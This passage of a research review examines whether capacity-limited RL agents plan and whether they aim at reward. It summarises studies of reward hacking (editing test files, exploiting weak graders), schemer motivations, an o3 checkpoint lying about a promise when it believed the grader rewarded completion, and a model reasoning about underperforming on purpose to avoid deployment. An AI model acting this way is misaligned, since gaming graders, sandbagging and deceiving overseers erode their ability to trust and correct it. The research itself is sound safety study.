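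These experiments don't show that deeper networks plan. Depth also helped much less with other training methods. Several standard methods based on Bellman-style updates gained nothing from more than four layers, and extra depth helped little when robots learned from a fixed set of data.

### Planning inside a trained agent

More direct evidence of a learned general procedure comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a bad move can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a network trained on puzzles with four boxes. Its designers hadn't given it a model of the game or a planning algorithm, but it could run its three layers three times before each move and carry information forward.

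The researchers looked for signs that the network represented its future moves. For each square, they trained a linear formula to predict from the network's internal activity whether the agent would later step there, and from which direction. They trained another to predict where the agent would push boxes. Both did much better than similar formulas that used only the picture of the board.

Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It sometimes began with an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first was blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate during the wait.

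To check that the agent used these plans, the researchers altered them. They designed 200 puzzles with a short and a long path to the boxes, and changed the network's activity to represent the long one. The agent then took the long path and solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. Random changes of similar size had this effect in about 30% of cases. Changing the planned route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

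Training can therefore produce a search without anyone designing one. Vendrov's exception seems to apply here, since Sokoban offers few reliable shortcuts and the same plan rarely works in two puzzles. The network can also reuse its layers and store intermediate results, which fits Hubinger and colleagues' expectations. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network without this kind of memory, so memory may help without being essential. They leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. The plans also don't establish whether the agent is aiming at reward or at getting boxes onto targets.

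### Tasks that compete for capacity

The cost model assigns the same cost to every environment, but some tasks are easier to combine than others. *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid. The goal is in one of two places, and the agent can see which. A limit on information restricts how finely the agent can distinguish between situations, and it chooses the distinctions that let it imitate an optimal policy as closely as possible.

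The agent can use many of the same moves for both goals if they lie in similar directions. If they lie in opposite directions, it has to distinguish between them. With enough capacity, it reaches either goal efficiently. With less, it may specialize in the easier or more common goal, or adopt what Turner and colleagues call a coverall strategy, which serves both moderately well.

A simpler version shows when each is best. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a column of three squares, and the goal is at the top or bottom. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount rate is 0.9. The agent has no information about its position or the goal, so it goes up with the same probability at every step.

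| How often the goal is at the top | Return if the agent always goes up | Best chance of going up | Return at that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.79 |
| 70% | 0.70 | About 63% | 0.81 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 100% | 0.95 |

Moving at random is worthwhile when both goals are fairly common, because the agent eventually reaches whichever one is present. When one goal is rare enough, the agent does better by giving up on it.

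In Turner and colleagues' model, a tight limit on information can reduce performance more on a simple task than on a complicated one. An agent with one bit of information can nearly master two goals on opposite sides of the grid, since it mainly has to know which way to go. With less than one bit, it does worse than an equally limited agent whose goals are in neighbouring corners. Reaching neighbouring corners perfectly takes more information, but the routes to them have more in common.

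Turner and colleagues also prove a bound on the cost of limited capacity. If $D(R)$ is the smallest average mismatch with the optimal policy that an agent can achieve with $R$ bits, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's return falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{D(R)}}{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At a discount rate of 0.9, the bound is higher than the maximum possible return of 10 unless $D(R)$ is below 0.02. It is therefore of little use for agents with very tight limits, which are the ones most likely to specialize or use a coverall strategy.

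### Worlds too big to learn once

An agent can also keep learning rules for its current surroundings and overwrite them when the surroundings change, rather than settle on fixed rules or a fixed procedure. This may be best if the big world hypothesis is true. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) describes this as the hypothesis that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which therefore can't represent the optimal policy. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) similarly starts from a small agent that can't store all the information available in its world.

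Suppose the coin sorter receives a signal showing the correct tray after it drops each ambiguous coin. As before, 70% of these coins belong on the left, but now they arrive in runs, which last on average 14 coins for the left tray and 6 for the right. Always choosing left is still correct 70% of the time. A machine that uses whichever tray was correct last time makes a mistake only when a new run starts, about twice in every 20 coins, so it is correct 90% of the time.

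The overall frequencies never change in this example, yet the machine does better by continually changing its rule. Javed (2020), in *Learning Online-Aware Representations using Neural Networks*, makes the same point about worlds in which the near future tends to resemble the recent past. We could also describe the better machine as following one fixed rule with a single bit of memory, so whether a limited agent is learning or just remembering can depend on which of its parts we count as the policy.

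Relearning can make a larger difference when there are many environments. The earlier agent with 5,000 bits can store rules for 41 out of 200 environments, so if all are equally common, it has a suitable rule about 20% of the time. Suppose it instead uses some of its storage for a learning method that can find a rule for any environment in 100 steps. If it stays in each environment for 1,000 steps, it has a suitable rule 90% of the time. If it stays for only 100 steps, it has to move on as soon as it has learned the rule, and the stored rules are better.

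The relearning agent combines a general method of learning with special rules for acting that take little computation. It needs feedback while in use, and the mistakes it makes while learning must be tolerable. A collision avoider, for example, shouldn't learn each new aircraft's behaviour by trial and error.

Making the agent bigger may not remove the need to relearn. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an agent as a finite part of an unlimited world that computes the agent's own operations. However large the agent is, there are patterns of behaviour it can't produce. The researchers prove that such an agent does worse if it stops learning, but only on an objective they call interactivity. This objective rewards behaviour that the agent can predict if it keeps learning but not if it stops. An agent that stops learning scores zero almost by definition,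 so the theorem doesn't show that every agent with an ordinary reward should keep learning; the can robot, for example, could find its best policy and stop.

Lewandowski and colleagues also tested whether networks can keep adapting when the agent observes only its own actions. Networks that used only linear operations sustained their interactivity, and deeper ones reached higher levels. Standard nonlinear networks soon lost theirs, although they can represent a much wider range of policies. An agent with enough capacity may therefore fail to keep relearning, even when that would be its best policy, because its training method stops working well.

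## Whether a general procedure would aim at reward

Bush and colleagues found plans in their Sokoban network, but this doesn't show what the network was aiming at. The same question arises for any agent whose limits allow a general procedure, because the procedure needs an aim and reward is only one candidate. The agent's limits affect which aims it can pursue well and whether pursuing an aim is worth the time.

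### Four ways to pass a test

Suppose a developer trains a language model to write programs and scores each program by the share of tests it passes. Nearly all the tests are correct, but one test of a calendar program wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year.

An agent that pursues reward works out what will pass the tests. If it suspects that the tests wrongly treat 2100 as a leap year, it writes a calendar that does the same.

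An agent that pursues the task works out what the user needs, writes a correct calendar, and fails the faulty test. It may plan just as thoroughly as the agent that pursues reward.

Another agent follows context-specific rules, such as closing every bracket it opens or checking for leap years when a program handles dates. It passes the faulty test only if one of its rules happens to give the wrong answer.

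The last candidate has an explicit aim, such as reward, but relies on stored rules. It writes most of the calendar by habit and thinks about the grader only when something looks unusual. Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, credit this idea to Vivek Hebbar, who discussed it in *How training-gamers might function (and win)* (2025). The agent gets most of the speed of rules, but it has to know when to override them. If it never does, it behaves exactly like the collection of rules.

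When every test is correct, all four agents can earn full marks.

### What training reinforces

In 2022, Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't expect an agent to aim at reward just because it was trained with reward. When an attempt gets a high reward, training strengthens the computations that produced it. Suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward after turning right towards the exit. The update strengthens whatever made the agent turn right, which probably involved telling exits from walls. The agent need not have represented the reward at all, so the update may do nothing to make reward its aim.

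Paul Christiano replied that training also selects between policies. An agent that understands its situation well will tend to score better by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to favour pursuing reward over time. Turner relies partly on the fact that agents don't try everything, and so may never discover what pursuing reward would bring them. Christiano doubts that this matters much, because real graders are imperfect and reward often departs from task completion, so the agent would not have to stumble on a rare opportunity to cheat.

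Christiano also conceded that even an optimal policy might not represent reward, because a complicated mix of heuristics could be faster or simpler. Turner answered that this had not been his point.

Turner's argument is mostly about the search gap, since training may fail to find a policy that pursues reward even if that policy would score best. Christiano's concession is instead about the best policy in the class. If the agent has little time or storage, that policy may be a collection of heuristics, in which case even a perfect search would not produce an agent that pursues reward.

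### Aims that rise and fall with reward

Reward depends on what an agent does, so training can strengthen any aim that leads to the right behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of an agent that wants a high number in the log file where the developer records rewards. If the agent can raise that number only by passing tests, it acts just like an agent that pursues reward. If it learns to edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, it no longer has a reason to pass the tests, and training will weaken the aim.

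A less capable agent can therefore do well in training with a wider range of aims. For example, an agent that can't edit the log can do well by aiming for a high number in it.

Other aims require more capability. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a "schemer", an agent that wants something far in the future, such as a great many paperclips. It seeks reward during training because it expects to have more influence over the future if its developers deploy it. To succeed, it must understand how reward leads to deployment and recognize when it is safe to act differently. An agent that only aims to put a closing bracket after an opening one needs hardly any such understanding. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that distant aims depend more on good decisions for their success. Poor planning therefore makes distant aims less likely to succeed, much as a bird that can't foresee its next worm does better with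 a substitute reward.

When two aims earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common may win. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) shows this in a simple model, where training adjusts the probabilities of several ways of acting. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of one way of acting, it is proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$, and training changes the parameter $\theta_i$ at the rate

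$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for acting that way and $\bar r$ is the current average reward. If two ways of acting have the same reward, the more common one gets the larger update, because the agent tries it more often. This makes it more common still.

Suppose that at first 6% of attempts pursue the task and succeed, 4% pursue reward and succeed, and 90% fail. By the time 99% of attempts succeed, the equation implies that about 92% of the successes come from pursuing the task. If the 6% and 4% were swapped, about 92% would come from pursuing reward. The returns would be identical in both cases, so the developer could not use them to tell which had happened.

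In this model, the way of acting that earns the most reward eventually wins, whatever its starting share, as long as that share isn't zero. If pursuing reward took slightly more time than pursuing the task, and training penalised the delay, pursuing the task would earn more reward and eventually win. But that could take far more training than a developer would do. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly point out that, even after reinforcement learning, today's language models still behave much as their earlier training on text would lead us to expect.

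### When the agent can't do the task

An agent's limits can also make honest work less rewarding than cheating. Geodesic considers a model that can complete 80% of its tasks honestly but could get full reward on all of them by exploiting the grader, so honest work earns 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. If the two start out equally common, training leads to cheating. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model first learns to work honestly and turns to cheating only after much more training.

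The advantage of cheating depends on how capable the model is. If it could complete 99% of its tasks properly, cheating would gain it only 0.01 per task instead of 0.2. The advantage is greatest for a model that can find and carry out the exploit but still fails at much of the real work.

However, cheating isn't necessarily reward pursuit. A model might always edit the test file because that has worked before, without representing why it works.

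### Whether reward is the simpler aim

Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that training might favour a single general aim because it can guide an agent in every context and takes up few parameters. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) makes the same argument for several closely related aims.

"Get as much reward as possible" is a short description of a goal. But Mallen and Shlegeris note that people who argue from this simplicity usually mean the simplicity of the goal alone, not of everything in the network that helps to pursue it. An agent that pursues reward also has to know, or work out, what its grader rewards.

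Suppose an agent faces 200 tasks, and storing a separate goal for each takes 30 bits, or 6,000 bits in all. The 200 tasks share ten graders, each of which takes 300 bits to describe. The agent also needs 1,000 bits for telling which grader is in use. If the aim of getting reward takes another 30 bits, the total is

$$30 + 10 \times 300 + 1{,}000 = 4{,}030.$$

This is less than 6,000 bits because many tasks share a grader, and the agent could get that saving without representing reward at all. It could instead have ten aims, one suited to each grader, such as passing the tests or pleasing the reader. Those aims would need the same descriptions and the same way of telling which one applies, but not the extra 30 bits, so they would take 4,000 bits.

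Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, an agent might earn the highest reward by having one motivation for each.

Pursuing reward has a clearer advantage if the agent can work out what an unfamiliar grader rewards when it encounters one, because it then doesn't have to store a description of every grader. A language model may already have learned a good deal about tests and graders from its training text, and could use this knowledge with little extra storage.

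Following instructions is an equally general aim, though. An agent that does what the user asks can read its goal in the request, so it doesn't need to store a separate goal for each task either. An agent that pursues reward has to read the same request and also work out where the grader rewards something different. Simplicity alone therefore doesn't favour reward over instructions. The advantage of pursuing reward is the extra score when the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for.

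### New environments

Mallen and Shlegeris give another reason to doubt that training produces a collection of narrow rules. An agent sometimes enters a training environment for which it has no suitable rule but still knows which actions would earn reward. Training then strengthens the general aim that led it to those actions. They compare this with language models, which learn general patterns instead of memorizing their training text because a general pattern improves predictions in many more places.

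This argument holds only if the agent keeps encountering new environments. An agent that trains for long enough on a fixed set, and has enough storage, can learn rules for every environment in it, much as many of Wurgaft and colleagues' networks eventually memorized the urns they were trained on.

The argument also assumes that the agent can work out what earns reward in an unfamiliar environment. An agent that can't gets no benefit from aiming at reward, and might do better with a rule from a similar environment, even one that works only some of the time.

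### Thinking about the grader takes time

Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that training might favour agents that pursue reward over schemers, because the reward-pursuing agents can skip the reasoning about how reward serves a distant goal. A preference for speed might also favour collections of rules over both. But Hebbar points out that an agent with a general aim can use rules too.

Suppose a coding agent's stored rules earn it an average reward of 0.90 per task. In 2% of tasks the grader rewards something unusual, and the agent earns an extra 0.5 if it works out what that is. Averaged over all tasks, this adds 0.01. Working it out takes 200 words of reasoning, and each word reduces the agent's reward by 0.0001.

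An agent that does this reasoning in every task loses 0.02 to gain 0.01. The agent would do better to use 20 words to check for anything odd, and think at length only when it finds something. If the check is reliable, the agent uses 24 words per task on average and loses 0.0024.

| Agent | Reward per task after the cost of thinking |
|---|---|
| Uses only stored rules | 0.9000 |
| Reasons about the grader every time | 0.8900 |
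| Uses stored rules, with a quick check for oddities | 0.9076 |

If the penalty per word were ten times as large, the quick check would carry a penalty of 0.024, and the agent that used only stored rules would do best. An aim supported by rules therefore works best under a moderate time limit, while rules alone work best under a severe one. If the same unusual case came up often enough, the agent could store a rule for it and skip the check.

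Redwood Research argues that an agent can pursue return on each action without working out how to maximize it every time, because it can reuse most of the reasoning. It considers this aim somewhat less plausible when each action is a single token (a word or part of a word), because the network then has very little computation for each action.

If an agent reuses its reasoning in this way, it might go long periods without representing reward. Whether it still counts as pursuing reward depends on what it would do if it came to believe the grader rewarded something else.

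### A model of how reward-seeking spreads

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the argument about new environments into mathematics. It divides an agent's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about reward and then acts accordingly, and those in which it doesn't. Let $p$ be the share of reward-seeking attempts, $s$ their average reward, and $l$ the average reward of the others. The agent's expected reward is then

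$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,l.$$

The model calls $l$ the local skill, because it comes from habits that suit a particular environment and may not work elsewhere.

Training can increase $R$ by improving either skill or by making the better kind of attempt more common. If training follows the gradient and we express each quantity as log-odds, they change at these rates:

| Quantity | Rate of change of its log-odds |
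|---|---|
| Share of reward-seeking attempts, $p$ | $\alpha\,p(1-p)(s-l)$ |
| Reward-seeking skill, $s$ | $\beta\,p\,s(1-s)$ |
| Local skill, $l$ | $\lambda\,(1-p)\,l(1-l)$ |

Each skill improves faster the more the agent practises it, and the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ determine how quickly the agent learns each one. Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it earns more than the alternative.

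If reward-seeking starts out rare, the agent mostly practises its local skill, which may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. Once it does, reasoning about reward no longer gives an advantage. Reward-seeking can still win in a single environment if it starts with a large advantage and local skill improves slowly, or if reward-seeking skill improves quickly enough to overtake local skill.

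Adding environments favours reward-seeking if it transfers between environments better than local skill does. An agent that learns to think about the grader in one environment may then do so in the others, where its local habits are of little use. Above some critical number of environments, reward-seeking prevails over local skill. This number is larger when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

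Suppose the tendency to seek reward transfers completely between $N$ environments and neither skill transfers. While the chance $p$ of seeking reward is small, it grows at a rate roughly proportional to $N p^2$, so the time reward seeking takes to become common is roughly proportional to $1/(Np)$, with $p$ at its starting value. An agent that starts with a tenth of that chance therefore needs about ten times as many environments for reward seeking to become common before its local skill catches up.

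For example, suppose reward-seeking attempts earn 0.6 at first, other attempts earn 0.3, and the three learning constants are equal. The critical number is about 120 environments if 1% of attempts seek reward at the start, and about 1,200 if 0.1% do.

*Physics of RL* also reports simulations in which the environments differ and transfer depends on how similar they are. Reward-seeking again became more common as the number of environments grew, as long as it had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

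These assumptions largely determine the result. The model also assumes that both skills can eventually become perfect and that practising one doesn't improve the other. In reality, an agent that writes better code can use that ability whatever its aim. If local skill improved reward-seeking attempts but practising reward-seeking didn't improve local skill, reward-seeking would win more easily. *Physics of RL* proposes ways to measure these quantities in language models but reports no measurements.

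### The missing cost of reward-seeking

The model has no term for resource use and explicitly excludes penalties for long reasoning, so it is hard to apply to an agent with tight limits. One reader objected that a penalty for resource use could push the result either way. If local skills take a lot of capacity and reward-seeking works almost everywhere, the agent should end up seeking reward even if it rarely did so at first. But if reward-seeking depends on local skill in each environment, the agent might as well put its capacity into local skill and save the rest.

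Suppose we subtract 0.02 from the reward of each reward-seeking attempt to account for the extra reasoning. Once both skills are nearly perfect, attempts that use the local skill earn more, and reward-seeking declines. But if nearly all attempts already seek reward, the agent hardly practises its local skill, which may stay too weak for those attempts to earn more. A small penalty can therefore decide the outcome early in training but have little effect later.

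The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between environments and has nothing to do with pursuing reward. The equations would also apply to a habit of carefully planning how to complete the task. They give a reason to expect general methods to spread when environments are diverse, but favour pursuing reward over pursuing the task only if thinking about reward earns more of it.

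### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

An agent that pursues reward should behave differently if it comes to believe that the grader rewards something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this prediction to test language models for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as how much a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition includes models that pursue reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

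The method uses two copies of the same model. One copy trains on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which imply that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones. The other copy trains on documents that imply the opposite. Both copies then write code. If $R_1$ is the rate of double quotation marks in the first copy and $R_2$ the rate in the second, the size of the shift towards the grader is

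$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. In earlier experiments, the documents described only one party's preferences, and models inferred what everyone else wanted. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

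The researchers checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to slightly favour the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

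Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 from capabilities-focused training that included no safety training. Over this training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Its preferences among those three changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

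They also tested whether the model would lie. In one task, it has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't complete the task without it. One set of documents implied that the grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other implied that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants tasks completed.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
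|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the formula above, the shift towards the grader is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The late checkpoint was therefore much more likely to do whatever it believed the grader would reward, whether that was lying or being honest. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could succeed by falsifying reports.

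Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations for the change, including that the late checkpoint was only better at absorbing or recalling the documents, and found that none adequately accounted for it. The model's preferences between users, leadership and the law changed less, which also suggests that it had become more responsive to the grader in particular.

Another test used models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. The documents shifted one feature of coding style towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that cheated. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents didn't mention editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that trick.

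The evidence about o3 comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the invented documents might also have changed the models in other ways. Still, these results are hard to explain with a fixed set of rules that never refer to the grader. They fit either an agent that works out each time what the grader will reward, or one that relies on rules but can override them when its beliefs about the grader change.

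These comparisons provide little evidence about how an agent's limits affect its aims, because each varies the training while the network's capacity stays the same. The early and late checkpoints are the same network at different stages of training, and so are the two versions of gpt-oss-120b.

### Reasoning about oversight during training

The same o3 training run also shows how often a model thinks about its grader unprompted. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, written for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied what they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario it was given. For example, a model working on an impossible coding task might wonder what hidden tests will check.

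Metagaming increased during capability training, both in tests of alignment and in difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in the task about falsifying reports, the share of attempts with metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. So the model came to use more of its reasoning to think about its grader.

How much the model reasoned about being evaluated also depended on its incentives. In one test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that a high score would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. This reasoning increased greatly during training, but it did not increase when a low score would prevent deployment. A model with a limited budget for reasoning might well learn to think about oversight mainly when doing so could change its actions.

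*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes an even simpler test of the same model. The user asks for one kind of number, but a hint in the prompt indicates that a different kind would earn a reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. It did so even when the hint was in Brainfuck, a hard-to-read programming language, and the model had to decode it by reasoning alone. It didn't follow the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward".

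Decoding the hint takes a lot of reasoning and provides only one fact about the grader. A model that had to answer in a few words would probably have to ignore the hint, even if it had the same aim.

Later safety training reduced metagaming much more in some tasks than in others. In the task about falsifying reports, its rate fell from 54.9% at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the version of o3 that OpenAI released. In the impossible coding task, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large fall means the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

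They also find it hard to say whether such a model wants reward for its own sake. One commenter on the toy environment thought that following such an obvious hint showed that the model cares only about its current reward, since a schemer would avoid giving itself away. The reply was that a model might reasonably expect its developers not to retrain it drastically, so it could follow the hint whatever its longer-term goals were.

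### Experiments that vary size or reasoning

A few experiments vary the model's capacity, but they don't measure reward pursuit. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) compared how well models of different sizes could anticipate a flawed evaluator and how much they exploited it. Anticipation and exploitation both appeared only above a certain size. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.62 for anticipating the evaluator and 0.48 for exploiting it, while one with 14 billion scored 0.78 and 0.65.

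We would expect this if a small network can't represent its grader well enough to benefit. Such a network has to rely on rules or pursue the task. But the smaller models may also have failed for other reasons, such as being too weak at coding to carry out an exploit.

Above that size, extra parameters may make less difference. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using a weak, exploitable grader. During training, the grader began to give the models credit for points they had not earned before. A stronger panel of graders rejected a growing share of this new credit, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. The panel rated the larger models' answers as better, but those models exploited the weak grader no less than the smaller ones did.

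*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compared models that could reason in writing before answering with models that could not. When the reward had an easy exploit, the models that could reason found it sooner, but both kinds ended up exploiting it almost as much as possible. Reasoning may therefore help a model find an exploit faster, but a model can still learn the exploit as a habit without reasoning first.

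A model can learn to fool a grader without pursuing reward, so these results don't show which aim the models had. A more direct experiment would train networks of several sizes in the same environments, with different amounts of time to reason, and then use invented documents to change their beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. The results for small networks could be hard to interpret, because even the large models in those experiments sometimes failed to recall the documents while working on more complicated tasks. A small network that ignored the grader's preferences might be following rules, pursuing the task, or failing to recall what the documents said.
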